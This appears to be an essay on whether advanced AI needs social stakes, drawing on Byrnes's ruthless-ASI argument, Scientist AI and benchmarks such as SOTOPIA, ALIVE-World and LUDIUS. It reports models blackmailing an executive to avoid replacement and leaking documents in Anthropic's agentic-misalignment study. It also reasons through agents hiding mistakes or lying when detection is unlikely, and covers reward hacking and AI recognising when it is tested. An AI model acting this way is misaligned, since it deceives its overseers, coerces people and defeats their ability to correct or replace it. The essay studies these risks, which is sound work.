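Language models have become much better at mathematics and programming, apparently with little help from any society of agents. Developers trained them by rewarding answers that passed automatic checks. If advanced reasoning required social interaction, this training should have worked much less well.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think the success of these models supports the social view. They describe a study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning often reads like a discussion between speakers with different points of view, who raise objections, check each other's steps and settle their differences. Evans and colleagues call this a "society of thought". Nobody trained the models to reason this way, but conversational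 reasoning becomes more common when developers reward a model only for accuracy. The researchers also prompted and amplified the conversational style directly, and they report that it accounts for part of the models' advantage on hard problems.

This is good evidence that arguing with oneself helps. But in each case a single model wrote all the speakers' parts, and no speaker could be held to what it said or lose reputation for being wrong. The models may also have learned how to argue from the many human arguments in their training text. So the study seems to show that a model can get some of the benefits of a discussion without having anyone to discuss things with.

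Evans and colleagues would reply that robust reasoning is a social process even when it happens inside a single mind. But if "social" covers that, a mathematician who works alone for seven years is also engaged in a social process, and it is hard to imagine any reasoning that would count against the claim. They have a stronger case when they say, like Farrell and colleagues, that the models' abilities come from the record of human communication, but that doesn't mean a learner has to join the society that produced the record.

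### What is company needed for?

The experiments support the fairly modest claim that other agents often help. They provide opponents, examples and fresh problems, and in games such as StarCraft II, machines that trained against them probably became better than they could have against a fixed opponent. Most of these benefits are also available from other sources. A curriculum designer can supply increasingly difficult problems, and an archive can supply examples to copy. Which source is more efficient depends on the task.

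Partners matter more when the task is itself social. Someone learning to negotiate needs people to negotiate with, because they adapt to what she does, while a recording of old negotiations can't react when she tries something new. But her partners don't have to hold her to the result. Trainee diplomats practise on one another, and an AI system could practise on copies of itself or on simulated people. If the simulations weren't realistic enough, it might become very good at dealing with other language models but remain poor at dealing with people.

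None of these results shows that an artificial agent must take part in a society to become intelligent. As with the studies of children, nobody varied accountability while keeping everything else the same. But training alone can't give an agent a record of having kept its word to somebody. Ruth might lend to Paul because he has repaid her before. An equally capable stranger would lack that advantage, though only because of what Ruth knows about him, not because of his intelligence.

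### AGI as a crowd

In a different version of the social thesis, general intelligence will belong to the society rather than to any of its members. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), a DeepMind Institute essay, suggests that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents" that can do more together than any single model. In their earlier paper, Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow "like a city". They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, so in their view the system was more intelligent than he was. They imagine agents that copy themselves when they meet a hard problem, give each copy a part of it, and recombine the results.

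Another group at Google DeepMind has a similar idea, which it calls "Patchwork AGI". According to the Russian news report *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), the five researchers think it plausible because specialised agents can divide up a problem and check each other's work, and because hiring a cheap specialist for each step may cost less than running one very capable model throughout. They acknowledge that there is no convincing evidence yet of a collective with the breadth of general intelligence, and that AGI could also arrive as a single model. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, likewise lists better coordination between agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models and more data, new kinds of technology, and AI that improves itself.

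If general intelligence arrives in this way, the individual agents may gain nothing. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that when living things merge into a larger unit, the parts tend to become simpler. Mitochondria, once independent organisms, now rely on genes in the cell's nucleus, and the specialised castes of highly social insects have smaller brains. A part that is too clever can threaten the whole, as cancer threatens a body. They regard human culture as an exception so far, because people move between many groups and none has absorbed them completely. A company that ran a crowd of agents would have good reason to make most of them small, cheap and obedient.

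It is also doubtful whether these collectives are really societies. Dividing labour requires only that each member do its job, but taking part in a society also requires that members can place obligations on one another and challenge one another. When an agent makes ten copies of itself and merges their results an hour later, the copies don't negotiate their terms and can't refuse the work. A freelance translator offered one chapter of a book can negotiate or refuse, and she can sue if she does the work and isn't paid.

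Evans and colleagues think that institutions for agents could provide some of this. Their model is the courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined positions, whoever fills them. That may be enough to produce a sound judgment, but a judge also answers for how she fills the position, and others can overrule or remove her. The consultant Mark Neely makes a related objection to the DeepMind Institute essay in *Agent networks* (2026). He agrees that the quality of the work doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine fills a role, but insists that a named person must own the system that fills it.

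The Patchwork AGI proposal comes to much the same conclusion. It calls for every agent to have a lasting cryptographic identifier linked to a responsible owner, and for significant actions to leave a record that others can check. It acknowledges that no such system exists on the necessary scale, and that agents' identifiers can be copied or forged. Even if the system worked, it would only help find the person behind the agent.

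## Is an intelligence without social stakes more dangerous or safer?

Finding the person behind an agent lets people know whom to blame, but it doesn't change what the agent tries to do. An AGI with no social stakes might turn out like a sociopath or like a calculator. People use the word "sociopath" for someone who doesn't care what happens to others or what they think of him, and such people can do great harm. A calculator doesn't care about these things either, but people aren't afraid of it.

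To answer this question, we need to distinguish between caring about others, caring about one's own treatment, and being answerable. An agent cares about others if their welfare matters to it for its own sake. It cares about its own treatment if it wants others to like it, trust it or keep it running. It is answerable if others can demand an explanation from it and sanction it. *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* (Sznycer, 2019) describes a similar division in human emotions. Guilt leads people to make amends when they have given too little weight to someone else's welfare, while pride and shame concern how much others value them.

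Caring about others, wanting their approval and being answerable for one's actions often occur separately. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a retired nurse alone with her dying daughter, cut off by a blizzard, where nobody will ever know how she behaves. He predicts that more than 90% of people in her place would comfort the daughter, which would show care without any reputation at stake. A vain politician may crave applause without caring about the crowd. A company run entirely by software could be answerable for its debts without caring about anything.

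### Imitation and search

Byrnes describes the nurse in a discussion of his 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, which argues that an intelligence without human social drives would be extremely dangerous. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.) He admits that ruthlessness would be strange to expect of something picked at random, since most things, such as clods of earth, have no intelligence at all. But a system that built a company over many years, or invented a new science, could not be choosing its actions at random. Byrnes thinks that, in practice, only two things could explain how it finds the right ones.

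One is imitative learning, in which the system learns what a skilled person would do and does the same. The other is consequentialism, in which the system wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that will bring them about. In symbols,

$$\text{imitation:}\quad \pi(a \mid s) \approx p_{\text{human}}(a \mid s)$$

$$\text{search:}\quad a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid s,a)\,V(o)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is an action, $o$ is an outcome, and $V(o)$ is the value the system assigns to that outcome. The imitator takes each action about as often as a person would, while the searcher takes whichever action scores highest.

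Suppose both apply to Ruth for a loan (the figures here are invented). The loan is worth 100 points to the searcher. Ruth grants 40% of honest applications and 90% of those that exaggerate the applicant's income. The programmers catch 10% of the searcher's lies and deduct 200 points for each one they catch. Honesty is then worth 40 points on average and lying is worth 90 − 20 = 70, so the searcher lies. It would stop if the programmers caught more than a quarter of its lies, and start again if it got better at hiding them. If 5% of human applicants exaggerate, the imitator exaggerates about 5% of the time.

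This is what Byrnes means when he calls search ruthless by default. The programmers want the system to learn that lying is bad, but it learns only that getting caught is bad. A system told to make somebody happy might find that forcibly drugging them is the surest way to do it. Byrnes cites examples that DeepMind collected in 2020 of systems that satisfied an objective as written without achieving its purpose. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on another block and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm turned the red block over instead.

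Byrnes thinks that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and that they are not ruthless by default because the people they imitate mostly aren't. But he doubts that imitation can lead to superintelligence. Since the Ice Age, humans have created science, industry and a world economy worth about $100 trillion without anyone supplying them with training data. He attributes this to search carried out by human brains. For AI to do the same, somebody would have to modify language models to rely on search, or invent a different kind of system that does. He expects either kind of system to be ruthless unless researchers first discover how to prevent it.

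### The wish for approval

Humans search and plan too, yet most aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which he treats as part of the brain's reward function. In *Social drives 1* (2025) he discusses Sympathy Reward, the pleasure of thinking that a friend is happy and the displeasure of thinking she is suffering. The battery-sharing robots in the previous section had a very simple version of this. Sympathy Reward is not enough by itself to make an AI safe, because an AI that wanted only human happiness might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip.

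*Social drives 2*, also from 2025, describes Approval Reward, the drive that Byrnes considers more important for restraint. It makes people feel good when somebody they like or admire seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased. Imagining that person's reaction produces a fainter version of the feeling. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may imagine such reactions 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and that pride comes from doing so.

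Approval Reward can therefore work when nobody is watching. Someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay anxious even though he knows the spider can't get out. In the same way, Byrnes says, people who are sure nobody will find out can still feel that breaking a rule is bad. In the loan example, this would be like deducting 60 points for every lie, discovered or not. Lying would then be worth 90 − 60 = 30 points, less than honesty, and better concealment would not help.

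Byrnes argues that an ordinary reward signal does not have this effect. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he imagines somebody secretly pressing a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. He expects the robot to learn a desire to be *noticed* following the rules, because the reward depends only on what she sees. The brain's reward function, by contrast, responds to the person's own thoughts.

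Byrnes thinks the strength of Approval Reward depends on whose approval it is. The brain tracks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and high-stakes interactions cause bodily arousal. The reward is strongest when a friend's reaction seems to matter a lot. This would explain why thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, and why even fairly independent people strongly want to please a famous person they admire. Byrnes also uses it to explain one kind of sociopath, whose arousal is so low that other people's approval hardly affects him, though he feels hunger normally.

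If Byrnes is right, a superintelligence with a human-like version of this drive might lose interest in our approval as it came to need us less. But its designers wouldn't have to copy the human version exactly. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers setting the machine to see everyone as a friend, and choosing whose approval it wants. It would then care about those people's opinion even if they could do nothing for it. Designers might therefore be able to build in the motive that social stakes normally support in people, without the stakes.

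The same notes explain why this could go badly wrong. A machine that wants immediate approval has a reason to flatter people. If it wants their eventual approval, it has a reason to manipulate them until they give it, and a powerful enough machine might brainwash them into adoring it. Byrnes finds some hope in people who try to live up to the standards of Jesus, or even of a cartoon character, since they can't win approval by tampering with the judge. He concludes that some such motives can survive a great imbalance of power but don't arise automatically. His favourite plan is an AI that takes pride in finding out the truth and telling people, even when they don't want to hear it. He expects this plan to fail too, but the others seem worse to him.

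Much of the theory is conjecture. Byrnes acknowledges that, as far as he knows, neuroscientists haven't yet identified the groups of neurons that he thinks distinguish friends from enemies. Psychologists also disagree about how much of our response to norms is innate. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Cecilia Heyes rejects the dominant view that humans genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for processing rules, and proposes a cultural explanation. This doesn't refute Byrnes, because a drive for approval is not specialised for rules. But the more people learn about norms from their culture, the more a machine might learn about them from what people have written.

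### Can a model keep the manners it has copied?

Several readers of Byrnes's essay thought he had overlooked the possibility that a model that imitates people may pick up something like their social motives along with their skills. If developers then train it to pursue goals, it might act as a decent scientist or entrepreneur would, and refuse to do anything terrible to succeed. One commenter thought this was more likely than not to work for AGI based on language models, provided that developers kept training the model to have a good character. He was a little less confident about superintelligence.

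Byrnes replies by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of several thousand years. To make progress like humanity's, the models would have to keep learning from their own ideas, and they would need some way of selecting which ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right to them, their mistakes would pile up. If they kept what worked, they would be training on results, and the influence of the original human text would shrink over the centuries.

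For example, suppose the human text is one unit of training data and each century adds another. After 99 centuries, the human text makes up 1% of the total. The commenter proposed continuing to add lessons in good character. If these made up a tenth of each century's data, their share of the total would rise towards a tenth instead of shrinking. He also pointed out that people interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have, which often reinforces those values.

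This seems a reasonable answer to the worry about dilution, but a tenth of the data may have much more or much less than a tenth of the influence. Nobody knows whether a model would stay honest if its character training taught honesty but lying kept producing better results. The commenter's plan also needs developers to attend continually to the model's character, whereas Byrnes is predicting what will happen if they don't know how to prevent ruthlessness.

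Byrnes doubts that language models could make such progress. He thinks a model can imitate a person before and after a month spent learning a new branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning itself in a way that would carry over to a subject nobody has invented yet. Since he wrote this in February 2026, GPT-6 Astra has worked out unfamiliar games without instructions, so a language model can learn at least some new things as it goes. But each game is small, and Byrnes is talking about whole fields of knowledge that build on one another.

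He names two results that would trouble him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped the imitation stage, trained a model purely by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and got something that wasn't ruthless. He probably would be too if a model stayed decent after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language.

Another commenter argues that ruthlessness backfires among people who know each other well. If he only pretended to care about his friends and exploited them whenever he could, they would eventually notice and he would have fewer close friends. An AI's overseers should notice even more easily, because they can record everything it does and examine its internal workings. Byrnes answers that keeping two stories straight is easy, and that people do it whenever they discuss the plot of a television series and then the actors.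 He thinks that lying tires most of us because we have consciences, and that a clever AI would recognise when its overseers were testing it.

Byrnes concedes that humans are evidence that a capable planner can also be kind, so a solution probably exists. But he adds that, for all he knows, making a kind human may require growing up with a human body, in a human community, at human speed. If so, a safe AGI might have to take part in social life from the start, which he doesn't think would be feasible. He offers no evidence for this possibility and mentions it mainly to explain why the human example doesn't prove that the problem has a solution.

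### A scientist that wants nothing

One reader asked why there should be only two ways to do impressive things. Byrnes replied that if another approach could plausibly lead to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is a fairly weak reason, and Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues described in 2025, doesn't fit neatly into either category. It would explain the world without having goals in it.

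Scientist AI would propose theories to explain its observations and use them to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. It would not try to please people, as chatbots are partly trained to do, or to get things done, as agents are. If Paul says he will pay on Friday, the system would treat his statement as something to explain. He may mean it, or he may want Ruth to stop asking.

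The system would not rely on its favourite theory alone. It would weigh each theory $T$ by how probable it is given the data $D$, so that the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, T)$$

Bengio and colleagues hope to use such a system as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the system would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. In an invented example, the best theory, with a probability of 90%, implies that an action is perfectly safe. A rival theory, with a probability of 10%, implies a 50% chance of disaster. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action even though the best theory implies it is safe.

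This is the best argument for an intelligence with nothing at stake. Scientist AI would have to understand promises, threats and reputations very well to predict harm to people, but it would not care whether people liked it or kept it running. It would recognise the patterns of social life without taking part in it, and its designers see this indifference as a safety feature.

It is less certain that anyone can build a powerful system like this. To find good theories, a system has to decide which ideas to explore, and that may itself involve search. Replying to a different proposal, Byrnes describes a mathematician who tries a method of proof, fails, and is then less likely to try it on similar problems. He regards this as reinforcement learning and thinks nobody can become an expert without it. But a system that searches for accurate explanations need not have a preference about what happens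 in the world, and Bengio and colleagues rely on that difference.

A user could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking how likely each possible action is to make her rich, carrying out the best one, and repeating the process. Her goal and the system's predictions would together form the kind of consequentialist searcher that worries Byrnes. Scientist AI might therefore be safe by itself but dangerous when used by someone who doesn't want a guardrail.

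### When a stake is a reason to lie

Giving a machine something to lose may make it behave well, as the fear of losing Ruth's trust does for Paul, but it may also give the machine a reason to lie. Suppose an agent has made a serious mistake, and the chance that its operators will replace it is 30% if it reports the mistake and 5% if it hides it. If staying in use is worth $S$ to the agent, hiding the mistake is worth $0.25S$ more than reporting it, so the incentive to hide it grows with how much the agent has to lose.

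An agent that wants to complete an order for twenty chairs has a reason to keep itself running until they arrive, even if it does not fear death. Alignment researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would have similar reasons to preserve themselves and gain resources. An agent with goals therefore has something at stake. Even if nobody makes it care about its reputation, it may value people's trust as a means to its ends, as a confidence trickster does.

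In Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", researchers gave models from several developers a goal and access to email at a fictional company. In one scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to have the model replaced. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Some did so even when the replacement would have pursued the same goal, so only the model itself was under threat. In other scenarios, some models leaked confidential documents when the company's aims conflicted with their own, even though nobody planned to replace them.

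The study does not show that the models wanted to survive. As with the tips and threats in prompts, the researchers only described a stake, and the models may have continued the story as if it were a thriller. The researchers also designed the scenarios so that the models had few other ways to achieve their goals. For safety, though, it may not matter much whether a model is afraid or only acting afraid, because a blackmail email does the same damage either way. In tests during 2026, agents went further and used their social skills on real people without authorisation.

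A different proposal would give AI systems a stake deliberately, but make them cautious about losing it. A commenter on Byrnes's notes recommends work on this by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Suppose an agent values $x$ dollars at

$$u(x) = 1 - e^{-x/100}$$

so that each extra dollar is worth less to it than the last. (The 100 is an invented figure.) A guaranteed $500 is worth about 0.993 to this agent, and all the money in the world is worth only 1. If a failed rebellion would leave it with nothing, it should rebel only if it thinks it has a better than 99.3% chance of success. By contrast, an agent that valued every dollar equally would give up the $500 for a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion dollars.

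Byrnes objects that an agent so keen on a safe $500 will also be keen to say whatever earns it. Suppose people ask it how to protect the world from a dangerous AI that somebody else is building, and pay for advice that sounds good. Flattering advice earns the $500 for certain, while honest advice may annoy them and earn nothing. They could wait to see whether the advice worked before paying, but if it failed, they might not survive to withhold the money. So a small, secure stake may discourage rebellion without encouraging honesty. It would probably work better for jobs whose results people can check soon afterwards.

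### Fitting in with changing norms

Some researchers think that alignment depends at least as much on the community around a machine as on the machine's own goals. In a 2025 paper that compares society to a patchwork quilt, Leibo and several of his co-authors on AI personhood reject the idea that everyone would agree on the same values if they reasoned for long enough. They think people with lasting disagreements live together through conventions, which differ from place to place and keep changing. On this view, developers shouldn't aim for a system that suits everyone everywhere. A system has to learn what is appropriate where it is, because a joke that is welcome in a comedy club may be cruel at a funeral.

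The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has worked on the institutions that make such conventions effective. She and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell compare an AI system's reward function to an employment contract, because neither can cover every situation in advance. If a firm pays a woman for each box she carries across a room, she will still walk around a vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows what others would say if she broke it, and in a dispute a court would read the obvious terms into the contract. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries lacks these social and legal reasons to avoid the vase.

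In a 2022 simulation, Hadfield, Leibo and others tested the value of enforcement among artificial agents that gathered berries. Some berries were poisonous, but the poison took effect only after a delay, which made it hard to learn which ones to avoid. When eating the poisonous berry was taboo and agents could punish offenders, groups learned to avoid it more successfully. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry helped further, apparently because it gave the agents more practice at recognising and punishing offences. The agents behaved well because of how others treated them, and their rewards did not require them to care about anyone else.

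Fitting in with local norms has limits as a safety measure. An agent that learns the norms of a corrupt office will help to hide the bribes. An agent may also change the norms it is supposed to follow. In his notes, Byrnes imagines a machine that respects social norms but also wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible. Over the years it might nudge society towards accepting a life of drugged contentment without ever breaking a rule. He thinks a machine proud of respecting people might notice this and stop itself, but he can't show that it would.

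Being answerable could help with both problems, since outsiders can challenge a corrupt office and people can object when a machine is changing their customs. People would have to be able to notice what the machine is doing and make it stop, but the machine wouldn't have to care about them. One of Byrnes's commenters suggested that ruthless AIs would never become very powerful, because people and other AIs would recognise them and refuse to deal with them. Byrnes expects every superintelligence to be ruthless, so he doesn't think there would be trustworthy ones to deal with instead. He also points out that if others couldn't read its mind, a ruthless AI would cooperate for as long as it benefited from doing so.

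Sanctions can restrain a ruthless agent as long as it needs something that people can take away, such as money, access or electricity. They would be much less effective against a superintelligence that had secured its own supply of all three. Such a system would spare people only if it cared about them or if they did not obstruct its goals.

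## What do present tests of social intelligence measure?

People need to know how a machine behaves around others before they rely on it, whether they plan to restrain it with sanctions or give it better motives. In some of the many tests for this, a system answers questions about a story, while in others it runs a shop or controls a household robot. The tests differ greatly in how much the system has to do, but much less in what it can lose by doing badly.

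### Where will Natalie look for the ring?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Psychologists often test it in children with a false-belief task. In a typical example, Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves the room. While she is away, Michal moves the ring to box B. The tester then asks the child where Natalie will look for the ring when she comes back. The right answer is box A, because she didn't see Michal move it. A child who answers "box B" knows where the ring is but hasn't considered what Natalie knows.

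The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave 40 tasks of this kind to language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a research assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote new tasks, because the models might have memorised published ones. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reports that the best of the 11 models tested, GPT-4, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of training. This is plausible, because a model that predicts stories well has to keep track of what the characters know.

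Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, showed that such results could be fragile. In one original task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that this changed what the person would believe. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) describes a similar problem in which Natalie stays in the room and watches Michal move the ring. The models that overlooked the apocalypse in Collins and Thorne's goat puzzle may have made the same kind of mistake.

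*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a reply to Ullman that he altered only two of the 40 tasks. GPT-3.5 was also weaker than GPT-4, which might not have made the same mistakes. But the mistakes still show that a model can pass a false-belief task without keeping track of anyone's beliefs.

Later researchers have looked for harder questions systematically. The program ExploreToM searches through possible stories for those that are difficult for models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored slightly above chance on questions about these stories. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but they show how much a result depends on the choice of questions.

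A model that answers the question about the ring incorrectly loses a mark. The model isn't part of the story, so Natalie can't complain that it misled her or refuse to ask it again.

### Knowing what a partner will do

*Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them sensibly. Most benchmarks measure only the literal kind, so Riemer and colleagues think even a perfect score would not show that a model can adapt to others.

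The difference is easy to see in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose a partner plays rock in every round. In round $t$ the partner plays $b_t$, the system predicts $\hat b_t$, and the system's own move earns it $r_t$ points, when the best reply would have earned $r_t^*$. Over $T$ rounds, we could measure the two abilities like this:

$$\text{literal accuracy} = \frac{\text{rounds in which } \hat b_t = b_t}{T} \qquad \text{functional loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^* - r_t\right)$$

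In an invented example, a system playing rock, paper, scissors correctly predicts its partner's choice of rock in 98 rounds out of 100, but plays each of the three moves about equally often itself. If a win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a defeat −1, it averages about 0 points a round. Playing paper every time would have scored 1 point a round. The system's literal accuracy is 98%, but its functional loss is about 1 point a round, the same as if it ignored its partner.

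Riemer and colleagues had language models play simple games of this kind with very simple partners. They report that models sometimes adapted poorly even when they predicted their partner's moves well, but also that models could adapt well without predicting well. For example, a system that always plays paper will beat a partner that always plays rock, without predicting anything.

Other tests also separate working out what people think from using that understanding. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) placed GPT-4o-mini, a small model, in simulated everyday situations where it had to choose a fitting action. Its accuracy was consistently low, and it did no better at reasoning about what one person believes than about what one person thinks another believes. *DialToM* (2026) has separate tasks for working out what the speakers in a dialogue think and for using this to predict how the conversation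 will continue.

Functional theory of mind is closer to participation than literal theory of mind is, because the system has to act and its partner may respond. But it is still a skill that someone could have without being answerable to anyone. In these games, a model that adapts badly earns fewer points, and the points are of no use to it after the game.

### A part in a conversation

In 2024, Mathur and colleagues observed that social AI researchers had made most of their progress using fixed or artificial data and laboratory interactions, and had paid less attention to relationships lasting days or years. They mentioned a few newer environments in which agents talk to one another, including SOTOPIA, which Xuhui Zhou and colleagues had introduced in 2023.

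In SOTOPIA, two agents play characters in a short conversation. Each character has a personality, a background and a private goal, and some have a secret. For example, one might want to sell a chair for as much as possible while the other wants it cheaply. The agents take turns to speak, make a gesture, do something physical or leave. A human judge or another language model then scores each of them on seven things:

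- whether it achieved its goal
- whether it behaved believably for that character
- whether it learned anything important
- whether it kept its secret
- whether the relationship improved or suffered
- whether it broke any social rules or laws
- whether it gained or lost money or other material benefits

SOTOPIA is a much richer test than a question about a ring, because an agent may have to give up some of what it wants in order to keep a friend. Giving away a secret or breaking a rule can only lower its score. But the friendship and the money belong to the character, so the model has no stake in either. It can cheat a friend in one conversation and then talk to a stranger in the next who has no reason to distrust it.

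### Selling clothes to simulated customers

In *From Vision to Interaction*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which partners can lose patience while the model is still interacting with them. They built a three-dimensional environment called ALIVE-World and used it to test 12 models that process both pictures and text. A model sees the scene from its character's position, reads what others say, and can walk, look, gesture and speak.

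In one scenario, the model works in a clothes shop and tries to sell to one to three customers, who arrive at different times. In the other, it joins three other participants in a discussion with no leader, where they might have to choose three of ten social enterprises to fund. The model tries to bring the group to an agreement while keeping as much of its initial answer as possible. Each scenario has 32 episodes of up to 15 simulated minutes.

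Language models also play the customers and the other participants, working from 30 profiles. A customer may be impulsive, careful about price or easily overwhelmed by choice. The simulation keeps a score from 0 to 10 for how willing she is to stay and talk, and others for how much she wants particular products. These scores can change as the seller speaks or moves. Xu and colleagues asked ten people to put themselves in the simulated characters' place and give their own scores, which correlated with the simulated scores at 0.72 and 0.71, slightly above the average correlation of 0.67 between one person and another.

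Before each action, the seller has to state what it thinks the customers feel and want. This lets the researchers compare what the seller infers about people with how it treats them, roughly as Riemer and colleagues recommend. The table gives some results from the shop. A wrong guess about an emotion earns half credit if it correctly identifies the emotion as positive or negative.

| Model | Emotions read correctly | Intentions read correctly | Customers' willingness to engage (0–10) | Customers who bought something |
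|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.6% | 76.7% | 8.09 | 62.5% |
| o3 | 43.0% | 77.0% | 7.73 | 56.3% |
| GPT-5 | 41.8% | 69.2% | 7.77 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.7% | 80.9% | 7.85 | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 63.6% | 74.2% | 6.35 | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 48.5% | 60.2% | 6.07 | 15.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best at reading customers, but Claude Opus 4.6 sold to more of them. The smaller Qwen model read emotions almost as well as Gemini but sold to half as many customers as Gemini did. In one episode, a related Qwen model recognised that a customer was sad and wanted practical clothes, but then recommended something unsuitable and made her more frustrated.

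Sellers also struggled with several customers at once. While one customer changed, some sellers waited outside the fitting room and ignored the other customers until they left. In the discussions, the models often failed to identify who was looking at whom. The best model was right 53% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 33% of the time, and sometimes mistook people looking at each other for people looking at it.

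Xu and colleagues don't report how a human shop assistant would score, so 62.5% could be excellent or poor. The models they tested are no longer the newest. The ranking depended partly on which language model played the customers, and the rankings produced with different customer models correlated at about 0.7. The number of sales is also an odd measure of social intelligence, because a shop assistant who talks impulsive people into buying things may not be treating them well. GPT-5 and o3 aroused much more desire to buy in impulsive customers than Claude Opus 4.6 did.

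ALIVE-World does punish some bad behaviour. A customer who feels that the seller is ignoring or pressuring her becomes less willing to stay and may leave without buying anything. But she cannot return her purchases, and apparently she doesn't remember the seller in later episodes. In the discussions, the other participants liked GPT-5 less than any other model, giving it 4.97 out of 10. Yet 71.6% of its initial answer survived in the group's conclusion, the second-best result. A person who got her way like this at work might find that her colleagues avoided her afterwards, but GPT-5 never had to work with the group again.

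### A week with Margaret and Arthur

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary life by placing the system in a household. A model controls a simulated robot that lives with an older married couple, Margaret and Arthur, or with one of several other households. The robot can, for example, speak, fetch things and operate the heating. The test covers six simulated weeks and has 750 scored episodes, most of them two to four minutes long.

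Kim and colleagues compare LUDIUS with 14 earlier benchmarks on three features: whether the system carries out physical actions, whether others' responses affect what it does next, and whether it needs to use a longer history. In MuMA-ToM and MMToM-QA, a model must infer what simulated people are thinking from what they do. In EgoNormia, it must judge which behaviour suits a situation. PARTNR and HomeLoop require it to act in a household, and WorldLines tests it over an extended history. LUDIUS has all three features and tests 15 social skills. However, a benchmark could have all three without its outcomes having any consequences for the system.

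Many of the episodes depend on what different people know. In one, Margaret has told the robot in confidence that an old friend plans to stay. Arthur asks whether a friend is coming, and wants the guest towel ready if so and put away if not. To pass, the robot must leave the towel where it is and neither reveal nor deny the visit. It can suggest that Arthur ask Margaret. Where possible, the simulator checks the result directly, for example by recording who is holding an object at the end. For conversations, another language model judges the robot's replies. That model agreed with the majority of three human judges on 46 of 50 sample items.

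The table shows the percentage of episodes that each model passed, for some of the 13 models. Requests in the third column's episodes usually affect several people, who may want different things.

| Model | All episodes | Several people | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0 | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.3 | 71.0 | 86.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 77.0 |
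| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.9 | 62.0 | 83.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 69.3 | 56.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 13.0 | 22.0 |

Kim and colleagues do not report a human score here either. Part of the very large gap between GPT-4o and the newest models has little to do with social understanding. GPT-4o often wrote a sensible reply without using the command that makes the robot speak, so nobody heard it. Scores also depend heavily on the surrounding software. In three of the households, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46.2% of episodes with a minimal interface and 79.5% with better tools, memory and instructions.

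The models were better at remembering facts about people than at working out what people knew. In the three main households, the best models from six developers passed an average of 87.4% of the memory episodes but only 66.1% of the theory-of-mind episodes, where their scores ranged from 26.7% to 86.7%. In about half of the leading models' theory-of-mind failures, somebody was about to act on an outdated belief about where an object was, as in the example of Natalie's ring, but here the robot also had to speak up to correct the belief, and it didn't do so in time.

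Another set of episodes tested whether the models were following the rules of the house or only habits learned in training. These episodes took place during the Korean Lunar New Year, when the family serves elders before children. Kim and colleagues reversed such rules in 11 episodes. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed under the original rule, it also passed under the reversed one. In the other case, the model ran out of steps. This is good evidence of what Leighton calls norm-sensitivity, at least when somebody states the norm. The results don't show whether a model could object to a rule or answer for breaking one.

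### The robot that promised to come back

Some revealing failures in LUDIUS involve promises. In one case, Emily asked the robot to make sure she stopped what she was doing at 10:20. The robot has no alarm or timer and should have told her so, but all six leading models promised to come and tell her when it was time.

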